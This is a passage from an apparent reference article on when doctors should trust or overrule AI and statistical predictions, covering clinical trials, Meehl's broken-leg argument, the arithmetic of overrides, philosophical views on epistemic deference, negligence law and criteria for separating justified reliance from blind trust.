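The doctors' median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers ran the cases through GPT-4 alone three times, and its median score was 92 per cent. After adjustment, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it, though the confidence interval ran from 2 to 30 points.

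We can't tell from the scores whether the doctors saw good answers and rejected them. Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have prompted the model poorly. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several attempts, whereas 14 of the 50 doctors had used the model at most once before. Clinicians had already gathered and summarised the facts of each case, which is a large part of a doctor's work. A doctor who did reject the model's advice in 2023 was not being careless, because she had little evidence that it was better than she was at such cases.

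AI helped doctors more in later trials. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients in five cases, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025), since extended to newer models, tested 101 general physicians on cases adapted from real requests for specialist advice. Each physician wrote plans for six patients, two with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Specialists had rated thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm, and an automated grader scored the plans against these ratings.

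The physicians did better with AI, but still scored lower than many AI systems did alone. Those using GPT-5.4 exchanged messages with it fewer than two times on average. In the transcripts, it often suggested an appropriate step that the physician left out of the plan. If the physicians had added all its suggestions to their plans, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than GPT-5.4, so the plans and the suggestions each included things that the other lacked.

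Doctors can overrule a machine by leaving out its suggestion, which is less visible than refusing an order but can do as much harm. Wu and colleagues also scored a plan of doing nothing, which could have led to severe harm in 37 per cent of cases, a higher rate than for any AI system they evaluated. Some of the physicians' omissions may be less serious than they were scored, because the grader could count a step as missing if the plan only implied it. Many of the omitted steps also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a busy doctor may not write down.

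### Warnings from electrocardiograms

Those doctors were working on written cases, but *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a randomised trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 hospital patients. A program read each patient's electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and estimated the risk of death. In one group, it sent the physicians a report and a warning about high-risk patients. Within 90 days, 3.6 per cent of the patients in this group died, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group, or about one death fewer for every 140 patients. The confidence interval for the relative fall in the death rate is wide, from 1 to 30 per cent.

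Most of the benefit went to patients with high-risk electrocardiograms, the only patients the program sent warnings about. Their death rate fell by 31 per cent. They also received more intensive care when their physicians had the warning, though the researchers could not establish exactly how the warnings saved lives. The trial compared sending warnings with not sending them, so it does not show how often physicians dismissed a warning or whether they were right to do so. Still, the results indicate that a physician who routinely ignored the warnings would probably have lost some patients who could have lived.

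But a warning can help patients only if it changes what doctors do. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* describes a trial of a program that looks for weakly pumping hearts. Deaths did not differ significantly between the groups (4.3 per cent with the program and 4.5 per cent without it). Almost the same share of patients in each group had a heart ultrasound, the obvious next test. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, reviewed nine studies of AI in use and concluded that its benefit seems to depend as much on who receives an alert and what they do about it as on the model's accuracy.

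### Clinical and statistical prediction

The argument over whether to trust the expert or the formula is much older than these programs. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of combining information about a person. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the information in her head, while in statistical prediction, a formula or table combines it by a fixed rule. Both methods can use the same information, including human impressions. For example, a formula could include a nurse's rating of her own worry.

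One early study compared two ways of predicting which prisoners would succeed on parole. A simple count of up to 21 facts about each man was more accurate overall than the judgement of prison psychiatrists, who also left many cases undecided.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined the results of 136 studies of human health and behaviour. On average, formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than clinicians. Sixty-three studies clearly favoured the formula, 65 found little difference and eight favoured the clinician. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covered only predictions by mental health practitioners, also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate.

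The formula's lead was larger when the clinicians had interviewed the person, and clinical experience did not measurably reduce it. These results count against the idea that experts do better because they know the person. One likely reason for the lead is that a formula gives the same answer whenever it receives the same facts, whereas a doctor may judge the same chart differently on a Monday morning and a Friday night. Still, the choice of method made little difference in nearly half of the studies, and the results do not prove that a new medical program will beat a doctor.

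The psychologist Gordon Allport objected that even if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80 per cent chance of doing so. Hanhart and Zohar similarly object that the evidence for a model's accuracy concerns a population. Meehl replied to Allport that a man who has to play Russian roulette once would still want the revolver with one bullet rather than five, even though the odds come from imagining many games.

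### The broken leg

Meehl thought people should sometimes overrule the formula. In his best-known example, a formula gives a 90 per cent probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then someone learns that the professor has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would ignore the formula, which does not account for broken legs because they are too rare to have appeared in its data.

The broken leg is such a good reason to overrule the formula because the formula does not already include it, there is hardly any doubt that it happened, and it almost settles whether the professor will go out. The pets' prescriptions on Kathryn's record come close to this standard, because a phone call to the vet could have confirmed them and they would have explained much of her score. The leukaemia of Beebe's patient does not, because it was only a partial reason to doubt the alert.

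The philosophers Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout accept the broken-leg example, but argue in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment* (2005) that people think they have found such exceptions far too often. They cite studies in which experts who saw a formula's prediction and were free to depart from it did no better than the formula alone. Bishop and Trout attribute much of this to overconfidence. Every patient is unusual in some way, and a doctor who dislikes a prediction can usually find a detail that seems to explain why it doesn't apply.

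This is a strong argument against overruling a formula on a hunch, but it does not show that a particular detail is irrelevant. In the eight studies that favoured the clinician, the clinicians had usually received more information than the formula. However, it is hard to tell useful extra information from information that only feels useful.

### When overruling pays

A hospital can find out whether its doctors are seeing real broken legs by counting how their overrides turn out. Suppose that a formula is right in 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and a doctor overrides it in 100 of them. Whenever her override is correct, she repairs one of the formula's mistakes, and whenever it is wrong, she spoils one of its right answers. If k of the overrides are correct, the total number of right answers is

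800 + k − (100 − k) = 700 + 2k.

| Correct overrides out of 100 | Right answers spoiled | Mistakes repaired | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 20 | 74% |
| 40 | 60 | 40 | 78% |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 80% |
| 60 | 40 | 60 | 82% |

Overriding therefore improves accuracy only when more than half of the overrides are right. The doctor can be less accurate than the formula overall, but she must pick out cases in which it is more likely to be wrong than right. If she picked cases at random, only about 20 of her 100 overrides would be correct, as in the top row.

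This becomes harder as the formula improves. When it is right in 80 per cent of cases, the odds that it is wrong in any one of them are 1 to 4. A reason for doubt must therefore be more than four times as common among the formula's mistakes as among its right answers. In general, if a is the formula's accuracy, the reason must be more common among its mistakes by a factor of more than

a / (1 − a).

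That factor is 9 for a formula that is 90 per cent accurate, 19 at 95 per cent and 99 at 99 per cent. A doctor whose hunches were good enough to correct an old program may make predictions worse by overruling a new, more accurate one, even though her judgement has not declined.

A formula can also be accurate overall but poor for one group of patients. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 patients have a rare condition and the formula is right for only 20 of them. A doctor who overrode it for all 50 would be right 30 times, raising the total number of correct predictions from 800 to 810. She would need to know that the formula is poor for this group, but she would not need special insight into each patient.

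The break-even point of one half assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. When they are not, the treatment threshold used for the sepsis alerts applies. If missing an illness is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, overruling a reassuring result makes sense when the patient has more than about a 5 per cent chance of being ill (1/21). Overruling a warning makes sense only when the patient has more than about a 95 per cent chance of being well (20/21).

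### Overrides in a study of skin disease

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), doctors' overrides fell well short of one half. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. They then saw the answer of a program called CORA and the textbook and guideline passages it cited in support. After judging whether each passage supported CORA's answer, they could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

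In 171 cases the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right, and in 61 of these the physician did not adopt CORA's answer. In another 48 cases the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, and the physician kept the original answer in 31. Only about a third of these 92 refusals were correct.

| Physician's view of the cited passages | Refusals that were correct | Refusals that were mistaken | Share correct |
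|---|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA's answer | 8 | 28 | 22% |
| None supported it | 23 | 33 | 41% |
| All cases | 31 | 61 | 34% |

The physicians' refusals were more often correct when they thought the cited evidence was poor, but even then most were wrong. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5 per cent. If the physicians had always adopted its answer, they would have lost the 48 cases in which only they were right but gained the 171 in which only CORA was, and their final accuracy would have been about five points higher.

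These results don't show that physicians should always defer to the program in a clinic. The numbers are small, particularly for CORA's mistakes, and the questions came from examinations. Everything relevant was on the page, so the physicians had no chance to use contextual judgement, such as noticing that a patient had a new medicine in her bag or was hiding a rash. But when physicians and the program have the same question in front of them, as they did in this study, the case for overruling the program is weak.

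### Should the verdict replace the doctor's own reasons?

Philosophers disagree about what someone should do with her own reasons once she knows a better judge's verdict. Linda Zagzebski argues in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that the verdict should replace them. She adapts the idea from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who compared authority to arbitration. Two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator are asking him to weigh their arguments for them, so they should not treat his ruling as one more argument to weigh against their own.

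The main support for her view is the track-record argument. If an authority is right more often than you are, you do best by adopting its verdict each time, and mixing in your own opinion only brings back some of your mistakes. Suppose that a light flashes green 80 per cent of the time and red 20 per cent, in no order that anyone can detect. Someone who always guesses green is right 80 per cent of the time. Someone who tries to be cleverer and guesses red in a fifth of cases is right only

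0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent

of the time. A doctor is in the same position if she knows that a program errs in a fifth of cases but has no idea which.

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) applies the debate to machines and sets out the main objections. Jennifer Lackey argues that replacement can trap people in a corrupt community. If a follower sets aside her own reasons whenever her leader speaks, she may have no way to notice that he is misleading her. Lange thinks the danger is greater with AI, because a program doesn't show hesitation or self-doubt, and its user may assume that its output already takes into account whatever she knows.

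A defender of replacement can answer that the program's verdict replaces only the doctor's reasons about the question, not her reasons for trusting the program. She could adopt its reading of a scan without weighing her own and still not rely on it blindly, because she would stop as soon as she learned that the scan belonged to another patient. This is a good answer when the evidence of error concerns the program or its data. It is less convincing when the only sign of error is that the verdict looks absurd, because the doctor needs her own knowledge of the subject to see that.

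Christoph Jäger and Katherine Dormandy object that replacement cuts a belief off from the grounds a person already had for it. Suppose a doctor has correctly worked out why a patient is breathless before a program gives the same diagnosis. If the program's verdict replaces her reasons, her belief rests on an output she can't explain, and she seems to understand the illness less than before. A defender of replacement can reply that she may keep thinking about her reasons, but they shouldn't decide what she believes. But the defender then concedes that she needs more than accuracy, because she also has to treat the patient and explain the illness to him.

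Some authorities have not considered everything that a less expert person knows. Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann's version of replacement helps with such cases. They argue that an authority's verdict gives you a reason to distrust your own handling of the evidence. That seems right when a doctor and a program have both examined a shadow on a scan. But the program's verdict gives the doctor no reason to distrust her knowledge of a fact that the program never received, such as the professor's broken leg.

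Lange proposes a total-evidence view, on which the doctor adds the program's output to her other reasons and gives it great weight. She should normally defer to a program with a proven advantage, but may decline to under certain conditions, such as when she has evidence that the program probably did not use. In most cases this would lead to the same decision as Zagzebski's view. Lange hopes that it would also preserve doctors' skills, since they would have to stay alert for reasons not to defer. But doctors who defer by default may get little practice. Polish doctors stayed formally in charge after AI was introduced, but this did not clearly protect their skills, since their colonoscopies without AI found fewer growths than before.

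The two views differ more over how confident the doctor should be. Suppose that a program is right in 90 per cent of yes-or-no cases and a doctor in 70 per cent, and that their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the probability that the program is right is

0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 79 per cent.

When the doctor and the program agree, the program is right about 95 per cent of the time. The doctor should accept its answer whether or not she agrees, for the reason given in the track-record argument. But if she had entirely replaced her own opinion with the program's, she would be 90 per cent confident in both cases, and would miss that the program is about four times as likely to be wrong when they disagree. That difference could decide whether she orders another test.

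The arithmetic therefore supports replacement when the doctor only has to choose an answer, has the same information as the program, and cannot tell when it is wrong. It supports the total-evidence view when she knows something the program doesn't, or when her next step depends on how sure she is. Someone who weighed all the evidence correctly would never do worse on average than someone who ignored part of it. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did worse because they gave their own answers too much weight.

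Meehl's distinction suggests a way around this. A hospital could record the doctor's judgement before she sees the program's, then combine the two by a fixed rule that weights each by its past accuracy. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) cites a Max Planck study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of humans and AI systems were more accurate than either alone, because humans and AI systems made different mistakes. The doctor's reasons would still count, but she would not decide how much. A broken leg would remain an exception, since a rule can't assign a weight in advance to a fact nobody foresaw.

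### Could ignoring a better predictor be negligent?

A patient harmed by a doctor who ignored a program known to be more accurate may sue the doctor. Berz considers how English law might respond. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if she followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. Since *Bolitho* (1997), that opinion must also withstand logical scrutiny. A common practice of ignoring a good program could therefore protect doctors at first, but not once it had become impossible to defend.

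Berz argues that greater accuracy alone should not create a duty to use a program. A program that beats the average doctor may not beat a particular doctor, and its average accuracy may hide poor results for patients with rare conditions or from minority groups. Before doctors are expected to use a program, regulators should have approved it, and a body such as NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, should have endorsed it. Doctors should also be able to find out what it is for, what data its makers used and where it performs badly. Berz would then expect a doctor to use the program or explain why she didn't. Unease alone would not be a good explanation, but a patient's refusal or a case outside the program's intended scope could be.

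Berz adds that a doctor has a duty to follow a particular output only if she can understand in clinical terms why the program produced it. This requirement may be too strict, since explanations have often failed to help doctors catch a program's mistakes. Suppose several more trials confirmed that warnings from electrocardiograms save lives, and NICE recommended acting on them. A doctor who left such a warning unread could hardly defend herself by saying nobody had told her which part of the tracing caused it. She would have a much better defence if she had examined the patient, found the electrodes were on the wrong way round and repeated the recording.

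A duty to respond to a warning is also easier to justify than a duty to accept it. Examining a patient again takes a few minutes, and a doctor can do it even if she thinks the program is probably wrong. Requiring her to give a risky treatment because of the output would be harder to justify, as Hart's case showed.

The law could also push doctors too far towards deference. Berz thinks a doctor who follows an endorsed program will normally have acted reasonably, unless she ignored its known limits or other evidence about the patient. If a doctor has to explain herself only when she departs from the program, she faces the kind of pressure to comply that Beebe described, even when she has noticed a broken-leg exception. Berz would have doctors record how they reached their decision whether they accept, modify or reject the program's output. A doctor who followed the program despite an obvious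 sign of error would then have to explain that too.

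## Criteria for telling justified reliance from blind trust

Berz proposes that doctors be required to record why they followed or rejected a program's output. Judging those reasons would require a standard, and three recent proposals each supply part of one.

### Lange's four conditions

Lange starts from a system that has shown itself more reliable than its user in some field. The user should withhold deference, or reconsider it, if any of these conditions holds:

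- domain mismatch: the question lies outside the system's validated domain;
- reliability undermining: evidence suggests that the system has a systematic bias or keeps making errors;
- conflicting authority: a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees;
- novel evidence: the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise the user should defer. Lange thinks few current systems qualify for such deference. A system would need sustained accuracy, continuing checks on its reliability, and a way for users to notice when one of the conditions holds. Narrow medical-imaging programs come closest to meeting these requirements.

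Some defeaters are evidence that the answer is false, such as bleeding that a resident can see in a retina the program has cleared. Others are evidence that the source is unreliable in this case, such as a vet's name on Kathryn's list of prescriptions. In either case, Lange would let the user give the system the overlooked fact and ask for a new assessment instead of rejecting the answer. This is easy with a language model but impossible with IDx-DR, which accepts only photographs.

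The conditions cover only what to believe, so they would not have settled Hart's dispute, which was about treatment. They also set no minimum strength for the novel evidence. The leukaemia of Beebe's patient would count as novel evidence if the program had ignored it, even though it was only a partial reason for doubt.

### Three competences that an assessor can observe

Hanhart and Zohar name three competences a clinician needs and, for each, describe behaviour that a teacher could look for in a clinic or a case discussion.

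| Competence | What the clinician works out | Observable behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated reliance | How far this output deserves reliance for this patient, apart from any trust in the makers and regulators | States which population the system was validated on and whether the patient belongs to it; names a condition under which she would not rely on the output |
| Awareness of distributed epistemic labour | Which parts of a conclusion came from people and which from software, and whether she can vouch for each | Maps the software's contributions to a diagnosis; identifies the last point at which someone used independent judgement |
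| Vigilance towards confidence-masked uncertainty | Whether a confident output, or one that agrees with her, is reliable in this case | Examines a case in which the software confirmed her view; explains what the confirmation did and did not establish |

Asking someone when they would not rely on an output is nearly a test for blind trust, but the answer isn't conclusive. A doctor might name no condition and still recognise a sign of error, or name several and ignore them when she is busy. A teacher could learn more by giving her a practice case in which the eye screen is clear but the patient mentions floaters.

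### Kinds of disagreement

Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, reject any single rule for deciding what to do when a doctor's judgment differs from a program's recommendation. They imagine a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung, chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut. An invented program called PE-TER, which performs about as well as doctors, recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr Parker would instead give no drug and watch the patient closely.

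The disagreement could have several sources. Dr Parker may have evidence that PE-TER's recommendation doesn't take into account, such as how well the patient looks. Both may draw on the same evidence, but with the recommendation giving more weight to the danger of the clot and Dr Parker giving more to the danger of bleeding. Or the disagreement may be over values, since the patient has had bad experiences with blood thinners and is afraid of them. Pozzi and colleagues argue that the appropriate response depends on the source of the disagreement. If evidence is missing, the doctor needs to gather more, but if the disagreement is over values, she needs to talk with the patient.

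They criticise three general rules. Always deferring to the software leaves out what only the doctor knows. Many guidelines demand a right to overrule the software, but this is of little help unless they specify when to use it, and overruling can do harm. They cite a 2015 case in which a person overrode the computerised safety system of a rollercoaster at Alton Towers in England, and five people were seriously injured. The third rule, which Kempt and Nagel proposed in 2022, requires a second doctor's opinion whenever the software contradicts the first doctor. With a lung clot this may take too long, and the second doctor may suggest yet another treatment.

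Dr Parker might instead choose a short course of blood thinners. Pozzi and colleagues present this as a way of learning from the program without deferring to it. It may be, but a compromise isn't necessarily safer than either alternative, and this one could expose the patient to some of both dangers. Pozzi and colleagues also leave explicit criteria to later research, so a doctor who accepts their whole argument still has little guidance. In Hart's case a second opinion worked well, but only because a doctor was within earshot.

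### A combined list

The following list is this reference's own synthesis of the three proposals and the cases:

1. **Grounds.** There is good evidence that the source is usually right about this kind of question.
2. **Fit.** The patient resembles the people on whom someone tested the source, and no known fact about the case makes that evidence inapplicable.
3. **Openness to defeaters.** The person would notice the signs of error that someone in her position ought to notice, and would act on them.
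4. **Proportionate checking.** She checks more carefully when a mistake would do more harm or would be harder to undo.
5. **Answerability.** She can reach someone who is able to explain or reconsider the decision, and someone will answer for it afterwards.

Reliance is justified when it meets all five criteria, or comes as close as the person's position allows. It is blind only when openness to defeaters is missing. A doctor who uses an untested program but drops it at the first sign of error is careless rather than blind. If she would ignore every sign of error, she is blind even if the program is excellent and her patients may do better than the careless doctor's. The criteria apply equally to anyone who overrules a machine, because that person is relying on her own judgement instead.

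In the table, "grounds" and "fit" therefore concern whatever the person went by, whether software, a protocol or personal judgement.

| Case | Grounds | Fit | Open to defeaters | Checking | Someone to ask | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clifford's shipowner trusts his ship | Safe past voyages | Poor: old, often in need of repair | No: he stifled his doubts | None | Those who had doubted the ship | Unjustified, even if she was sound |
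| Resident accepts a clear eye screen after asking about symptoms and retaking the picture | Good | Good with a better picture | Yes | Enough | An eye specialist | Justified, even if wrong |
| Hart refuses rapid fluids | Good on the kidneys, mixed on the fluids | Good: he had examined her | Unclear | Enough | A doctor, by luck | Justified |
| Charge nurse repeats the order | A standard protocol | Poor: dialysis | Apparently not | Too little | A doctor, whom nobody called | Careless, perhaps blind |
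| Beebe draws blood against her own view | Modest | Doubtful: leukaemia | Yes, but she felt unable to act | Enough for a blood test | A doctor, at a risk she feared | Reasonable compliance, not reliance |
| Lung radiologists recheck the tool's marks | Some real finds | Checked on the scan | Yes, less so when it agreed | Good | Colleagues | Justified |
| Breast radiologists dismiss marks at a glance | Many apparent false alarms | Unknown | Doubtful | Very little time | Colleagues | No clear answer |
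| Novices follow planted wrong suggestions | Good, as far as they knew | Good, as far as they knew | Limited by lack of skill | Little, with no patient at risk | Not reported | Reasonable, though wrong |
| Experienced radiologists follow them | The same | The same | Partly | Less than their skill allowed | Not reported | Less excusable, not blind |
| Swedish radiologists screen with AI | Good since the trial | Good | Yes: a radiologist read every picture | Two readers for the highest scores | Colleagues | Justified |
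| Kathryn's doctors go by her score | Weak | Poor: probably her pets' drugs | Unclear | None known | Kathryn and the vet | Careless, not shown to be blind |
| Flemish doctor does not refer a child despite unease | A virus was likelier | Doubtful: unusual cry | Noticed the sign | Depends on the advice to the parents | Parents, colleagues | No clear answer |
| Psychiatric nurses set aside violence scores | Knowledge of patients, poor feedback | Good | Partly: isolation hides mistakes | They asked what had provoked the patient | Colleagues | No clear answer |
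| Cardiologist does not phone every patient marked red | Experience | Unclear | Depends on whether outcomes could change the habit | Unclear | Colleagues | No clear answer |
| Staff respond to a red CONCERN icon | Good since the trial | Good in similar hospitals | Yes: they can see its basis | A fresh look at the patient | The patient's nurse | Justified |
| Physician acts on an electrocardiogram warning | Good since the trial | Good for similar patients | Yes, if she examines the patient | Quick and safe | A cardiologist | Justified |
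| Doctors gain little from GPT-4 in 2023 | Their own training | Written cases | Unclear | Unclear | Not reported | Not careless at the time |
| Physicians leave out GPT-5.4's good suggestions | Weaker than the program's | No private information | Doubtful | Little follow-up with the program | Not reported | Often mistaken |
| Physicians keep wrong answers against CORA | Weaker than the program's | No private information | Too little | They read its sources | Not reported | Often mistaken, not blind |
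| Polish doctors use AI in colonoscopy | Good | Good | May weaken with use | Needs periods of unaided work | Their hospital | Justified each time, risky over years |

Few entries amount to blind trust, partly because most records contain too little detail to show it. The charge nurse's case comes closest. Carelessness is easier to establish because a record can show that nobody read a list or called a doctor.

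### When the criteria conflict

Grounds and fit can conflict. In *Black-box AI in Medicine*, an Oxford thesis, Mishra argues that a doctor should judge a program by its accuracy in the narrowest group for which a figure exists, such as patients with the same disease. But narrower groups usually contain fewer people, so their accuracy figures are less precise. Suppose a program was right about 900 of 1,000 patients, including 14 of the 20 who closely resemble the doctor's patient. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 88 to 92 per cent overall, and from about 48 to 85 per cent for the 20 similar patients. If the program did worse on those 20 only by chance, the overall figure is the better guide. If the doctor knows of a reason why it should do worse on such patients, she should lower her estimate some way towards 70 per cent, its accuracy among the 20.

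Checking can conflict with speed, and it helps to state exactly when a check is worth making. Let e be the chance that the output is wrong, s the chance that the check would reveal the error, L the harm this would prevent, and C the cost of the check, including delay. The check is worth making when

e × s × L > C.

Suppose that 5 in 100 scores as high as Kathryn's include somebody else's medicines and that going through the list would reveal nine-tenths of these errors. If a wrongful refusal is 200 times as bad as the few minutes lost, then

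0.05 × 0.9 × 200 = 9,

against a cost of 1. The numbers are invented, but they would have to be very different to excuse not looking. Running IDx-DR again on a similar photograph fails the same test although it costs almost nothing, because s is close to zero. Reversibility matters through L, which is small when someone can put a mistake right the next morning. The formula leaves out the possibility that a check will overturn a correct answer, as happens when a doctor "checks" a good program against her own weaker judgement.

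There may be nobody who can explain an accurate program's output, while a colleague who can explain her own conclusions is wrong more often. For a single urgent diagnosis, accuracy should usually matter more, since being able to question a doctor about a wrong answer does little to help the patient. Answerability matters more when the treatment depends on what the patient values, or when somebody has to find out afterwards why things went wrong.

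Agreement is even harder to handle. Pozzi and colleagues cite research on "false confirmation", in which a doctor and a program make the same mistake and the doctor becomes more confident. So Hanhart and Zohar want clinicians to examine agreement as critically as disagreement. Doing so for every patient would use up most of the time the software saves, and agreement between two independent judgments is usually a good sign. A department could instead have a colleague reread, say, one in 20 of the cases in which doctor and program agreed. That would show how often they are both wrong without adding work to every decision.

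The list can't settle whether to rely on the nurses or the software on the psychiatric wards, because there are no good grounds for relying on either. The nurses still had to act. At most, the list supports choosing the response that is easiest to undo, when that is safe, such as sitting with an agitated man before isolating him.

### Does it ask too much of a busy clinician?

E. C. Mitchell, the intensive care nurse in California, told Scientific American (which calls him Elven Mitchell) that about half the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team were false. He said staff had to assess every one, which took them away from patients already known to be at high risk. Asking nurses like him to consider five criteria for each alert could keep them away even longer.

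Mishra suggests replying that anyone who uses a program to help with a diagnosis has to take some position on how accurate it is in this case, how its accuracy compares with her own, and how much weight it should therefore have. A doctor who simply goes with her own answer has taken a position on all three without noticing. She can choose only whether to think that position through.

This is right, but it doesn't give staff any more time. A better reply is that most of the work can be done away from the bedside. A hospital can establish the grounds for relying on a program once, before buying it, and can tell staff which patients it does not fit. Hanhart and Zohar compare this with prescribing. A doctor need not know how a chemist makes a drug, but she must know what it is for, when not to give it and what harm it can do. With similar knowledge of the program, a nurse mainly has to ask whether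 anything about this patient makes the output doubtful, and how bad acting on a mistake would be.

A hospital could also test the rules for using a program, as Mishra proposes. It could compare doctors who always stick to their own answer, doctors who move part of the way towards the program's, and doctors who do one or the other depending on the case. If one rule gave clearly better results, the hospital could teach it, and doctors would not each have to work out a theory of disagreement.

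### Is it only hindsight?

A vet's name on a list of prescriptions looks like an obvious clue to anyone who has already read about the pets. A critic could object that people will always identify "the signs someone ought to notice" in hindsight, by picking the ones that turned out to matter.

The legal and moral idea of reasonable foreseeability offers some protection. On this view, which Mishra favours, a doctor is to blame for harm she could reasonably have foreseen, whether or not she did. If she lacked some fact, her blame depends on whether she was at fault for lacking it. Suppose she uses a program for childhood diseases on an older patient, not knowing that its makers never meant it for him. If she skipped the training session that explained this, she is at fault for skipping it, an earlier lapse that philosophers call a benighting act. If nobody offered any training or mentioned the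 limit, she may not be at fault.

Philosophers disagree about how far back to trace the fault. Some hold that ignorance is blameworthy only if the person knowingly did wrong earlier, which would excuse nearly everyone. It might also excuse Clifford's shipowner, since he had talked himself into sincere belief. Others hold that ignorance is blameworthy if it came from a vice such as overconfidence, laziness or lack of curiosity. This second view fits the cases better, because Kathryn's doctors may never have known they were doing wrong when they left the list unread.

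Mishra describes a puzzle that foreseeability does not settle. A doctor disagrees with a program that is about as accurate as she is. She hastily assumes that she should stand by her own answer, and the patient comes to harm. Some experts on disagreement also hold that people may stand by their views against an equal, partly because this seems intuitively right, which was the doctor's only reason. Mishra sets out several solutions without choosing one. On the combined list, her fault would depend less on the policy she followed than on whether she had time to look again and whether the harm at stake was serious.

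Hospitals can also reduce hindsight bias when they review decisions. Reviewers could read what a clinician knew and did without learning how the patient fared, and the hospital could mix cases that ended well with cases that ended badly. If reviewers call a missing check careless only after they hear that the patient died, they are judging the outcome. Readers of Hart's case are in nearly the same position as blind reviewers, since neither news report gives the patient's outcome.

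### Lacking information, time or power

The strongest objection to the list of criteria is that clinicians often fail to meet them because of decisions other people made. Mussie (2026) makes this argument about African health systems in *Beyond the Algorithm*. Hospitals there often import software that foreign companies designed and tested on other populations. When the software contributes to a bad outcome, local clinicians have to explain the outcome, although they had no say in how the software worked.

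In Mussie's example, a program ranks patients in a rural clinic for referral to a distant hospital and puts an elderly widow low on the list because her medical risk is moderate. The clinician knows that the one person who can look after the widow is available only for now, and that if the referral is delayed, the widow may never make the journey. The ranking may be medically sound, and the clinician has the contextual judgement it lacks. But somebody elsewhere chose which factors the program uses, and the clinician may have no way to change the result.

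A clinician is less to blame for lacking information the harder it is to get. Mishra adds that doctors deserve less blame for misjudging statistical questions far outside their training than for mistakes about medicine. Kathryn's doctors can be excused for not knowing NarxCare's formula, which was then unpublished, but not for ignorance of what was on her list of prescriptions.

Lack of time can excuse a lot of unchecked reliance. Mussie points out that where staff are short and nobody is available to give a second opinion, relying heavily on software may be rational even when it is ethically risky. A clinician with three minutes for each patient can't be expected to recheck every output, but she should still spend the time she has on the patients for whom a mistake would be worst, and tell her managers that the time is too short.

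Power is the least visible of the three. Guidelines often require a human "in the loop", but Mussie argues that formal involvement is not the same as authority, because a clinician may be entitled to override a program and still feel unable to. Beebe and UC Davis, for instance, disagreed about how free she was to refuse. Hanhart and Zohar observe that the burden of answering for outputs they cannot question falls most heavily on the staff with the least standing to question them, such as nurses and technicians.

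A hospital's blame does not automatically reduce the clinician's, because responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided. A hospital that links an alert to a dangerous order is at fault for that rule, and a charge nurse who hears a good objection and doesn't call a doctor may also be at fault. Someone with no power to refuse can usually still state her reason, write it down and ask for a person who can refuse. Hart gave his supervisor his reason, but the published accounts don't record whether Beebe told a doctor hers.

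### What hospitals owe

For Hanhart and Zohar, a hospital's first duty is to ask, before it buys a prediction system, what a clinician can do if she doubts a result. If she can do nothing, her signature on the result adds no real check.

The hospital also has to find out whether the program works on its own patients. Scientific American notes that no single body in the United States vets medical AI as regulators vet drugs, and that hospitals often have to test it themselves. UC Davis tested BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing, alongside its existing monitors. Beebe found its alerts vague. Managers had told nurses that it could help to detect bleeding in the brain, but she said that the vital signs it tracked change late in such a stroke, and that it did not measure earlier signs such as slurred speech. The hospital dropped the device because its alerts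 offered no clear advantage. This was a responsible way to decide whether to rely on it, whatever one thinks of the hospital's sepsis protocol.

Staff then need a way for their objections to change something. Overruling a fixed program does not improve it, so the same error will recur unless the hospital collects these objections and acts on them. Mussie suggests that hospitals also count how often clinicians override a program. A low count could mean that the program is excellent or that everyone is afraid to challenge it. Asking staff in confidence whether they had wanted to override it would help distinguish between these explanations.

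Hospitals must also keep clinicians able to notice errors. The evidence that skills fade is more mixed than the Polish colonoscopy study suggests. Hanhart and Zohar cite a later prospective trial by Pedersen and colleagues that found no decline once doctors stopped using the AI. It also found no lasting gain, as inexperienced doctors detected more growths while the AI was on and then returned to about their earlier level. The danger for trainees may be that they never acquire the skill, which researchers call never-skilling.

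One remedy is to have trainees record their own reading before they see the program's. This need not make care worse. In a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians using a language model were about equally accurate whether they saw its assessment before or after forming their own. The trial used written cases, and Everett and colleagues treat the result as a hypothesis for further study. Recording a reading first also takes a few minutes, which an emergency may not allow.

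### What developers owe

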